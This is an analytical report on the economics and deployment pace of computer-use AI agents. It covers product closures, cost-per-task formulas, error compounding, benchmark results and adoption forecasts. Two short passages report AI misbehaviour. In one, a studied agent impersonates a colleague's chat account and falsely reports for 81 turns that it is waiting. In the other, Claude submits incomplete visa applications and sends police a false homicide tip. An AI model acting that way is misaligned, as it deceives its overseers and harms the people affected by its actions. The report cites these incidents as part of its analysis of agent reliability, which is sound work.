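These claims would be much easier to judge if customers published their own results. The named examples tend to come from vendors, and often don't involve agents operating software through a screen. OpenAI reports that Virgin Atlantic's engineers use Codex to rewrite old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, and that the airline's product teams research competitors with ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for general office tasks. Neither account describes an agent clicking through business software. There also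 seems to be no public audit of a computer-use agent like the one that found HUD's bots saved 7% of the hours its IT office had claimed.

*Computer use agents*, by Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu, recommends using agents in banking to check new clients' identities, process credit card applications, gather evidence of money laundering and handle disputed payments. All three work for Citi Ventures, an investor owned by the bank Citi. These uses are plausible because the jobs involve moving information between many old systems, but the paper presents them as opportunities and gives no results from a bank that has tried them.

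### What happened to the consumer products

OpenAI and Google have closed most of the products that introduced the public to these agents, and moved their functions into broader ones.

| Product | Ended | Where its functions went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent |
| Project Mariner | 4 May 2026 | Gemini API and Gemini Agent |
| Atlas | 9 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex |
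| ChatGPT agent | 2026 | ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser |

Operator lasted about six months as a separate product. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI announced in an update to *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator had become part of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, many people had been using Operator for requests better suited to deep research, a feature that searches the web and writes a report.

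ChatGPT agent combined the two and was popular only briefly. In *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, the technology news site The Information reported that it peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, and had fewer than one million a few months later. The figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, who said people didn't quite know what to do with a general agent that used a browser.

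OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users at the time, so the target was 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid. Only paying customers could use the agent, so the target was out of reach unless OpenAI planned to offer it free. That restriction does not explain as easily why the agent fell from four million users to under one million.

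The product's usage limits also made it a poor fit for office work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, which now says the product is no longer available, lists a limit of 40 requests a month on the Plus plan and most business plans. That is fewer than two per working day, which suits occasional errands better than regular work such as processing invoices. Serafini and colleagues found that almost no companies ran their workflows on consumer products. Companies instead built their own systems on the models' APIs or bought systems from specialist vendors.

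Google closed Project Mariner, its experimental browsing agent, without warning. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) quotes Google's Mariner page, which confirms the closing date and directs users to Gemini Agent for complex tasks. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, excluded Mariner because it couldn't complete the test tasks. Android Authority suggests Google closed Mariner because interest had moved to agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files and write programs as well as use websites.

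OpenAI's Atlas, a full web browser with a built-in agent, launched in October 2025 and lasted ten months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the closing date in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* and promised better browser features within ChatGPT.

ChatGPT Work can now use a browser as one of several tools. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser runs on a remote computer, where the agent can fill in forms and continue after the user has left. If a connected app can do the job directly, the agent may use that instead, and OpenAI advises users to prefer the app. OpenAI suggests using the agent to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software, among other tasks. The agent should ask for confirmation before making a payment or taking another action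 that is hard to reverse, so it isn't meant to run the whole job unattended.

Codex and ChatGPT Work together had about 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by The Next Web (2026). The figure doesn't show how many used the browser. These closures are therefore poor evidence that people have given up on computer use, but they suggest that few wanted it as a separate product.

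### What people do with a browser agent

The best data on how people use such an agent come from Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers Comet's use between July and October 2025 and draws on hundreds of millions of interactions. Five of the paper's six authors work for Perplexity. They and their co-author used software to classify the requests made to the agent by a random sample of 100,000 of its users.

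Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The most common task was helping with course exercises, at 9%. Six of the ten most common tasks involved searching for or summarising material such as products, research or social media posts. The top ten also included editing documents and managing account settings, but not moving records between business systems.

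The earliest users made nine times as many requests each as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October. The early group had access for about 15 weeks and the later group for only three, which could account for more than half of the ratio. The ratio may therefore be weaker evidence that enthusiasts dominate than it first appears.

Website owners can also limit what these agents do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. OpenAI warns that some sites block its cloud browser even when they work normally in the user's own browser. So even if a company lets an agent use its accounting system, a customer's portal may still block it.

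### How much of this work did RPA already do?

The work that Serafini and colleagues describe overlaps heavily with what RPA was doing years ago.

| Work agents now do | Earlier RPA example | What an agent can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect data from portals | IRS bot that checked vendors on several websites | Repair the script when a portal changes |
| Update customer records and orders | O2's credit checks and SIM swaps | Handle screens that the developer didn't foresee |
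| Use insurance portals | Xchanging's premium notes | Read documents that don't follow a template |
| Process IT tickets | None in the case studies above | Interpret a request written in ordinary language |
| Record the results of interviews | None in the case studies above | Turn a conversation into entries in a form |

Serafini and colleagues recommend agents for high-volume, repetitive work with stable rules and old interfaces or missing APIs, criteria that would also have suited RPA in 2015. They add that the computer should be able to confirm success immediately and that mistakes should be tolerable. These conditions would also have helped many RPA programmes.

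Computer-use agents most clearly extend automation in jobs that start with free text. A script can copy a candidate's name from one form to another, but it can't find the part of an interview that answers the question about salary. Before language models, a person would have had to fill in a template first, as Xchanging's staff did with brokers' data.

Agents can also help keep scripts running across many websites. The consumer goods company has the same problem as the clerk with forty portals, on a much larger scale. It kept its scripts and used the agent to repair them.

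## When does an automation cost less than the worker it replaces?

Scripts are usually the cheapest way to do a job thousands of times on a screen that rarely changes. Agents suit smaller jobs because they take less time to set up, but they lose much of their advantage if a person has to check everything they do.

### The cost of one task

The average cost of a task, *C*, is

*C* = (*B* + *M*) / *N* + *R* + *V* + *f* × *H* + *s* × *L*

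- *B* is the cost of building the automation and *M* is the cost of maintaining it over its life. For a person, these are recruitment and training.
- *N* is the number of tasks done over that life.
- *R* is the cost of running one task: computing and model charges for software, wages and overheads for a person.
- *V* is the average cost of reviewing a task.
- *f* is the share of tasks with a failure that someone or something detects, and *H* is the cost of putting one right.
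- *s* is the share of tasks with a silent error that nobody catches, and *L* is the average damage from one.

The table illustrates the formula for 10,000 invoices, using mostly invented figures. A clerk costs $36 an hour and enters an invoice in two and a half minutes, and a developer costs $50 an hour. The script takes four hours to build and eight to repair over its life, while the agent's instructions take two hours to write and revise. The run costs come from Schulz and colleagues, who measured 3 cents per report for their script and 19 cents for their agent.

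One invoice in twenty has a problem, such as a missing date, that takes a clerk five minutes to fix. Silent errors cost $50 each and affect 0.1% of the script's invoices, 0.5% of the clerk's and 1% of the agent's. In the last column, a clerk spends a minute checking each of the agent's invoices and catches nine in ten of its silent errors.

| Cost per invoice | Clerk | Script | Agent, unchecked | Agent, every invoice checked |
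| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build and maintenance | – | $0.06 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Run | $1.50 | $0.03 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Review | – | – | – | $0.60 |
| Detected failures | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.18 |
| Silent errors | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Total | $1.90 | $0.29 | $0.85 | $1.03 |

Silent errors are the unchecked agent's biggest cost. If each one cost more than about $70, it would be worth paying the clerk to check everything. Above $260, the unchecked agent would cost more than the clerk.

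The term *s* is the hardest to measure. The usual way to estimate it is to check a random sample of finished work against the original documents.

### When a script pays off against an agent

A script costs more to build than an agent but less to run, so it becomes cheaper once there are enough tasks:

break-even volume = extra build and repair cost / saving per run

Průcha and colleagues took 225 minutes longer to build their invoice script than to write the agent's prompt, a difference of $187.50 at $50 an hour. In Schulz and colleagues' experiment, the agent cost $0.157 more per report than the script. At that saving per task, the script recovers its extra build cost after about 1,200 tasks. Each two-hour repair costs another $100 and adds about 640 tasks, so a script that needs four repairs pays off after about 3,700.

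This calculation is also only an illustration, because the build times and run costs come from different jobs. It also leaves out errors. If the agent made one more silent error per hundred tasks than the script, and each error cost $10, the script's saving per run would rise to $0.257 and it would pay off after about 730 tasks. The saving will also change as model prices fall, but it isn't clear by how much, because Schulz and colleagues did not separate model charges from hosting.

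A department with 400 invoices a night would reach 1,200 in three nights. Now suppose each of the clerk's forty supplier portals receives ten invoices a month, and a redesign once a year breaks its script. Recovering the cost of each repair takes about 640 invoices, but the portal receives only 120 between redesigns, so the script never becomes cheaper than the agent, however long the clerk uses it.

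### How errors compound

An agent is more likely to fail on a job with more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step job succeeds about 61% of the time, and a 69-step job succeeds just under half the time. To finish 95% of 50-step jobs, an agent would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

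This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the job and that mistakes are independent. Neither is true of real agents.

**Agents can recover.** An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try again. If it corrected half its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and it would finish 78% of 50-step jobs. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied an agent that often got stuck clicking in the wrong place. When stuck, it recovered 54% of the time, abandoned its approach 37% of the time, and otherwise ran out of steps. Agents now click more accurately, but recovery still takes time and money. In a task to change a browser's search engine, one of these loops lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

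**Failures cluster on particular tasks.** In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 short desktop tasks, and it succeeded on 87.2% of attempts. It passed 42 tasks every time and failed six every time. If every task had been equally hard and the failures independent, it would have passed about 25 tasks every time and almost certainly would not have failed any task all five times.

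**One mistake can spoil the steps that follow.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The researchers also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

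Clustering raises the success rate of long jobs above *p*ⁿ, while mistakes that spread lower it. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured the net effect for agents that call APIs. Its 19 models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. The pass rate for 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the subtasks' own pass rates predicted. Part of this gap is probably because a chain did not always require the agent to repeat every earlier subtask, and successful runs typically made only 14 calls.

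In 77% of the failed runs in these chains, the agent put the system into the right state but then gave the wrong final answer, so accumulated mistakes didn't cause most of these failures either. In an accounts department, that would be like entering an invoice correctly but reporting the wrong confirmation number.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk for each minute of human work fitted results on research-engineering tasks. Under that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls, so agents do better on long tasks than his first model predicts.

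If some tasks are much harder than others, the risk of failure can appear to fall as tasks go on, because the hard ones fail early and those still running are mostly easy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis that used repeated runs to correct for this and found that the risk rose. The paper also reports that steps a model can do in isolation become harder inside a longer task. A company is therefore safer measuring how often an agent finishes the whole job than calculating it from the success rate per step.

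### Why checking everything can cancel the saving

To check an invoice properly, a clerk has to open the original, find the record and compare the supplier, number, date and amount. That can take nearly as long as typing in the details. If checking took two and a half minutes in the illustration above, the agent and the checking together would cost $1.93 per invoice, slightly more than having the clerk enter it.

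Some work is much quicker to check than to do, so Serafini and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that no labour is saved if a person reviews every output. With a one-minute check, the agent still costs about 46% less than the clerk. The saving depends on how long the check takes, and a cheaper model would barely affect it.

Reviewing a sample is cheaper than reviewing everything, and it works better when errors cluster. Suppose an agent gets the tax wrong on all 40 invoices from one supplier. A clerk who checks a random 5% of all invoices has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 40, and after finding one can correct the rest. If the agent instead made 40 unrelated mistakes, the clerk would catch about two.

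The best tasks to automate are those that immediately produce proof of success that a computer can read. If a developer spent eight hours building a program that compares each new record with the supplier's electronic invoice, and the program caught nine in ten silent errors, the agent in the illustration would cost $0.47 per invoice, less than half the cost with a human check. Almost all of the difference is the cost of the clerk's time.

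An on-screen confirmation is weaker proof, because a form can accept a wrong amount. Some tasks, such as submitting insurance claims that an adjuster may query later, can't be verified immediately. A company that automates them has to pay for human review or accept a larger *s* × *L*. It therefore makes sense to start with tasks that can be verified immediately, even if the others take up more staff time.

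### What an agent-hour costs

Serafini and colleagues at the investor Andreessen Horowitz estimate that running an agent costs $3 to $15 an hour, and typically $6 to $8. They compare this with about $10 for an offshore worker in India and $30 to $45 for a back-office worker in the US. For the agent figure, they started with one founder's estimate and checked it against model prices. For the US figure, they added benefits and overheads to the median wage of customer service representatives, $20.59 an hour.

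On this basis, they conclude that agents roughly break even with offshore workers and cost 70% to 80% less than US workers. But an hour of an agent's time doesn't buy an hour of a person's output. In the same article, they write that a task that takes a person two to three minutes can take an agent eight to ten. Combining the two sets of figures gives a cost per task:

| | Cost per hour | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
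| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | $3 to $15 | 8 to 10 | $0.40 to $2.50 |
| Offshore worker | $8 to $15 | 2 to 3 | $0.27 to $0.75 |
| US worker | $30 to $45 | 2 to 3 | $1.00 to $2.25 |

At the middle of the typical ranges, the agent costs about $1.05 per task, the offshore worker $0.42 and the US worker $1.56. The agent costs about two and a half times as much as the offshore worker and only a third less than the US worker. This comparison may overstate the agent's relative cost, because an employer also pays people for time between tasks. But the agent's hourly figure appears to cover only model charges, so monitoring and repairs would add to it.

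Serafini and colleagues present these figures as the worst case, in which a leading model works from screenshots throughout. A company can also start a hundred agents at once, which makes up for their lower speed when there is a backlog.

### How fast and expensive agents are in tests

Early results were much worse. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues reported that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills should manage in under 30 seconds. One of the two agents they tested cost an average of $2.43 per task. Model calls to plan the next action and judge possible ones took up most of the running time, and clicking took very little.

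Aggarwal and colleagues have the most useful recent data, because they ran all the agents on the same infrastructure. The table gives some of their results, with hourly cost calculated from the time and cost per task. The short tasks are from OSWorld and the long ones from OSWorld 2.0. Scores include partial credit, and costs include model charges but not hosting.

| Tasks | Model and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task | Cost per hour |
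| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | $21 |
| Short | Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | $16 |
| Short | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | $3 |
| Short | GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 | $0.54 |
| Long | GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15 min | $7.39 | $29 |
| Long | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 | $5 |

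The fastest good agents now take about as long on short tasks as people did in the original OSWorld tests, which was 112 seconds per task. The comparison is rough because the people did all 369 tasks and the agents did 50. Still, the gap in speed is far smaller than the one Serafini and colleagues describe.

One reason is that current models request several actions at a time. When Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra take a new screenshot after every action, its average time at the highest effort setting rose from 127 to 183 seconds, and its score stayed the same.

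Other 2026 tests found larger gaps. In *ComponentBench* (2026), the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest 21.5 times as long, though both used small models. Agents in *OSExpert* (2026) took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as experts on complex tasks. An agent using an insurer's old portal could easily be closer to these speeds than to the OSWorld ones.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed. Two of the agents cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for the people. Both ran on OpenHands, a system built around writing and running code, so the result is weak evidence about agents that have to click through screens.

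**Lower reasoning effort can make a task cost more.** Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds and cost $1.40 per short task at low reasoning effort. At medium effort it took 268 seconds and cost $0.59, because it no longer repeated actions that didn't work. Its score also rose from 34% to 58%.

**Long tasks can cost more per hour.** In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks how costs change as agents take on longer work, using software engineering as his example. At low effort on Aggarwal and colleagues' screen tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost 18% more per hour on long tasks than on short ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 59% more.

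A likely cause is that many agents send the model all their earlier screenshots at every step. The model then processes 55 screenshots over a 10-step task and 1,275 over a 50-step task. Developers can limit this by dropping old screenshots, but the agent may then lack information they showed.

Automating long tasks may save little if people have to redo the failures. People take a median of 1.6 hours on OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which would cost about $60 at $37.50 an hour. GPT-6 Astra costs $7.39 per attempt and fully completed at least a quarter of the tasks. If a person had to redo the other three quarters from scratch, the average cost would be about $52 per task before any review. Spending more than 12 minutes reviewing each result would cancel the saving. Raising the completion rate would save far more than cutting the model's price, even to zero.

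### How caching changes the result

Run caching lets an agent's cost per task approach a script's, because most runs replay saved code. If the code fails in a share *g* of runs and the agent then does the task, the average run cost is

*R* = cost of replay + *g* × cost of agent run

Suppose replaying cached code costs $0.030, the same as Schulz and colleagues' script, and an agent run costs $0.187. If the code fails in 5% of runs and the agent then does the task, the average cost is just under $0.04 per run. Caching would be cheaper than using the agent every time as long as the code failed in less than 84% of runs.

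This greatly weakens the case for writing the script by hand. The hand-written script now saves less than a cent per run, so recovering the extra $187.50 would take about 20,000 tasks, compared with 1,200 before. If the agent also repairs the code after a redesign, the company avoids much of the $100 cost of each repair. For the clerk with forty portals, caching could make even the rarely used ones cheap to automate.

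The calculation assumes that the saved code is as accurate as the developer's. To make sure of that, the company needs an independent check and often a test copy of the application. If setting those up took a developer as long as writing the script, the advantage in build time would disappear. Some tasks also can't be cached, because the models fail to produce working code or because every case takes a different path.

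Serafini and colleagues report that several companies use caching and that it lowers the cost per run over time, but they don't give a measured saving. The closest measurement is from Chen and colleagues' phone tasks, where an agent combined with scripts used about a fifth as many tokens as the agent alone.

In the invoice example, caching would reduce the cost of the automatically checked agent from $0.47 to $0.32, close to the script's $0.29. More than half of that $0.32 would be for the clerk's time on invoices with a problem, such as a missing date, and neither caching nor a cheaper model would reduce that time.

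## What do these patterns imply for the speed of deployment?

Computer-use agents will probably spread through offices faster than RPA did, but much more slowly than their test scores have risen. Predictions often confuse three dates: when a model can do a task in a test, when one firm makes money by having the model do it, and when most firms do the same.

With RPA, these dates were far apart. In the 2000s, scripts could copy invoices into a form. By 2015, O2 had reported that its robots paid for themselves within a year. In 2026, probably only 2% to 5% of small businesses and 20% to 50% of large ones in Europe and North America use RPA.

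A gap between what agents can do and what they are worth using for is already showing up in everyday jobs. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, checks predictions its author made in January. One was that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 or so guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, food and piñata. In August the author couldn't tell whether this had come true, because every component seemed to exist but nobody seemed to be using agents this way. One possible reason was that setting up the agent and paying for the model would cost more than anyone wants to spend on a party.

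### The case for slow deployment

RPA spread one process at a time because each process needed its own rules, access and testing, even though a script can in principle operate almost any program that has a screen. O2 had automated only 15 processes after about five years. An agent reduces the time needed to build an automation, but it still needs the company's unwritten rules, an account with suitable limits, and an independent check on its work.

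The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Better models speed up invention, but products can spread only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

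People who expect slow deployment often cite electricity as a precedent. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factories gained most when they stopped driving every machine from one central shaft, gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work. An office that has an agent type invoices into the old form and changes nothing else is a bit like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor.

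*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that, across 166 countries, 15 technologies were adopted an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. Agents will surely take less time, because they run on computers that offices already have, while the average includes railways and power grids, which took enormous amounts of construction. RPA didn't need construction either, so its slow spread is better evidence of how quickly agents will spread than the history of electricity is.

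Even programmers, who have adopted agents faster than almost anyone, face limits unrelated to the model. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. The agents produced more code, but the teams did not finish more software because human review became the bottleneck.

Managers have reasons to keep reviewing. The same digest reports that Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website and given police a false tip about a homicide. A finance director who reads that will probably want a lot of evidence that an agent is reliable before letting it submit anything at night.

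### The case for fast deployment

Trying an automation is now much faster, since a prompt takes minutes to write and a script can take hours. Coding agents can also write and repair scripts, as they do for the consumer-goods data company that halved its maintenance team. In earlier RPA programmes, the tools improved, but a developer still had to build every bot.

Agents also improve without any work by the customer. The best scores on short desktop tasks roughly doubled in a year. A company that has already written its rules, set up its accounts and built its checks can often switch to a better model by changing a setting and rerunning its tests. RPA bots don't improve by themselves, and they may do less if the screens they use change.

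Companies can also automate work without going through the screen. If a coding agent can connect two programs through their APIs in an afternoon, the company may never need an agent to click through either one. Office automation could then spread quickly while computer-use agents stayed fairly rare, so a forecast about one could easily be wrong about the other.

Spending on AI has grown faster than spending on RPA did. RPA revenue took six years to grow about four and a half times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8 times in 2025 alone, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of models in commercial use, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on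 ChatGPT in April 2026.

These figures are good evidence that companies can adopt AI agents quickly, but weak evidence about agents that operate screens. Quilici and colleagues date the surge from the rise of Claude Code, a programming tool. A programmer can install such a tool in minutes, try it on a copy of the code and discard bad results, but an accounts clerk can't do the same with the supplier ledger.

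### Where the RPA comparison breaks down

Experience with RPA is a good guide to the deployment problems that don't depend on how well an agent operates software. A better model would not have made IRS staff use their bot, or reduced payroll in an office where 40 clerks each saved an hour.

Experience with robotic process automation is a poor guide to which work is worth automating with agents. O2 required an automation to save the work of at least three full-time staff, which ruled out most of its smaller processes. If building an automation costs a tenth as much, one that saves a third of one person's time could pay off just as well. Agents can also take on jobs that start with free text, which scripts could not do.

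A company had to buy RPA and set up a programme to run it. By contrast, a software supplier can add an agent to a product that thousands of companies already use, and employees can start using a general agent for their own work without waiting for a programme. This kind of adoption could be very fast, though it mostly suits work that the employee checks anyway.

So the disagreement is largely about what was holding RPA back. Agents remove most of the obstacle if it was the cost of building and repairing scripts. But if it was the time organisations take to choose, check and approve changes, agents lengthen the queue of proposals because far more processes become worth proposing.

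### A firm with 100 workflows

A small model shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented. A firm wants to automate 100 workflows and has five integrators, each of whom works on one workflow at a time. If a workflow takes three weeks to integrate, the whole job takes

100 × 3 / 5 = 60 weeks

Now suppose agents cut the integration time to three working days. The same calculation gives 60 working days, or 12 weeks. But each workflow also needs approval from security, finance and the department that owns the data. Together they approve four workflows a month, so approving all 100 takes 25 months.

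When integration and approval run side by side, the slower of the two sets the finishing time:

time to finish = the larger of (workflows × integration time / integrators) and (workflows / approvals per month)

| Approvals per month | Finished if integration takes three weeks | Finished if integration takes three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 10 months |
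| 40 | 14 months | 3 months |

At four approvals a month, faster integration saves no time. Approval was already the bottleneck, since five integrators taking three weeks per workflow finish about seven a month. The firm might not have noticed because the integrators were always busy. With three-day integration, the bottleneck becomes obvious, because after 12 weeks all 100 workflows are ready but only 11 are in service.

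Approvals can also expire. If the firm must reapprove each workflow every year because the model or the screens have changed, four approvals a month can keep at most 48 workflows in service. RPA programmes face a similar limit when repairs take up all their developers' time.

Some of the approval time goes to paperwork that an agent could prepare, such as test results and a list of permissions. Testing is harder to speed up. Demonstrating an error rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 invoices without an error. A department that handles 400 invoices a night can reach that number in eight nights, but a supplier portal that receives ten a month would need 25 years. For small jobs, the firm therefore has to test on old invoices in a copy of the system, pool evidence from similar portals, or accept a weaker guarantee.

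The model covers one firm, and firms don't all start at once. Economists have often found that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to American farmers' use of a new kind of seed, and found that it spread faster where it was more profitable. On the simplest S-curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor each year. If 2% of firms have adopted a technology, the time until half of them have is

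ln(49) / ln(yearly growth factor)

because the ratio has to rise 49-fold, from 2:98 to 1:1. The result depends enormously on the growth factor:

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Years from 2% to 50% of firms |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 15 |
| 1.8 times | 7 |
| 3 times | 3.5 |

In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents of any kind in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, so the ratio of organisations scaling agents to those not scaling them grew by a factor of 1.8. Smaller organisations showed no such growth. If 2% of large firms now have computer-use agents, and the ratio of firms with them to firms without them grows at the same rate, half of large firms would have them in about 2033. The 2% is a guess, so the date only illustrates a fairly fast spread.

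### How past forecasts turned out

The easiest forecasts to check are about test scores. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI progress, includes predictions for OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. Epoch AI's article describes a separate survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, gave forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted score | Result |
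| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, for mid-2025 | 65% | 45.2% on the original tasks that summer; about 62% on the repaired tasks in late September |
| Survey median, for the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027*, for early 2026 | 80% | 72.1% in March and 80.4% in April, on the repaired tasks |

The 45.2% comes from *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, which concluded that agents were 20 points short of the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written a few months later, put them weeks, not months, behind. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come close to the forecast score in late September and that Agent S3 had reached 70% on 3 October with ten attempts per task. A commenter replied that progress was at least a third slower than predicted, so that two years of predicted progress would take at least three.

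The scores can't be compared that finely because XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Epoch AI also found that the lab had since changed another 10% of the task instructions, and warned that such corrections can make models appear to improve when they haven't. For the 2026 forecast, the first single model to score above 80% was Holo3, a specialised model. The scenario's score forecasts were slightly early overall.

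*AI 2027* also predicted that companies would advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but struggle to get people to use them widely. The short life of ChatGPT agent shows that this was right. In the scenario, slow procurement still delays the US Department of Defense's use of AI in late 2026, when AI is already taking some jobs. So people who expected very fast progress in AI did not expect every organisation to keep up.

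Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised this to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the forecast $18 billion.

The survey's respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected the three AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual figure, even though half of the respondents thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, but points out that the revenue figures are hard to reconcile with the claim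 about usefulness.

Gartner's record on RPA is mixed in a different way, as it apparently found sales to existing buyers easier to predict than how many organisations would become buyers. In 2019 it forecast that vendors' revenue that year would be $1.3 billion, slightly below its later figure of about $1.4 billion. But in 2020 it predicted that 90% of large organisations worldwide would have adopted RPA "in some form" by 2022. That was probably far too high, even though the phrase would count a company with one bot on trial.

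In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. It's too early to tell whether this prediction is right, but deployment could still be fast if it is. For example, if the number of projects tripled and companies then cancelled 40% of them, there would still be 1.8 times as many projects as at the start.

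### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and they differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that an AI company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

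The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, in April and May. Respondents forecast when a commercial system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Without that assumption, multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

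Differences in definition don't explain the gap, since the AI Futures Project's milestone is in one way the harder of the two, requiring AI to beat top experts. But the institute's panel answered six months earlier, before some dramatic new evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their own model.

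The panel was also too cautious about software tasks. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

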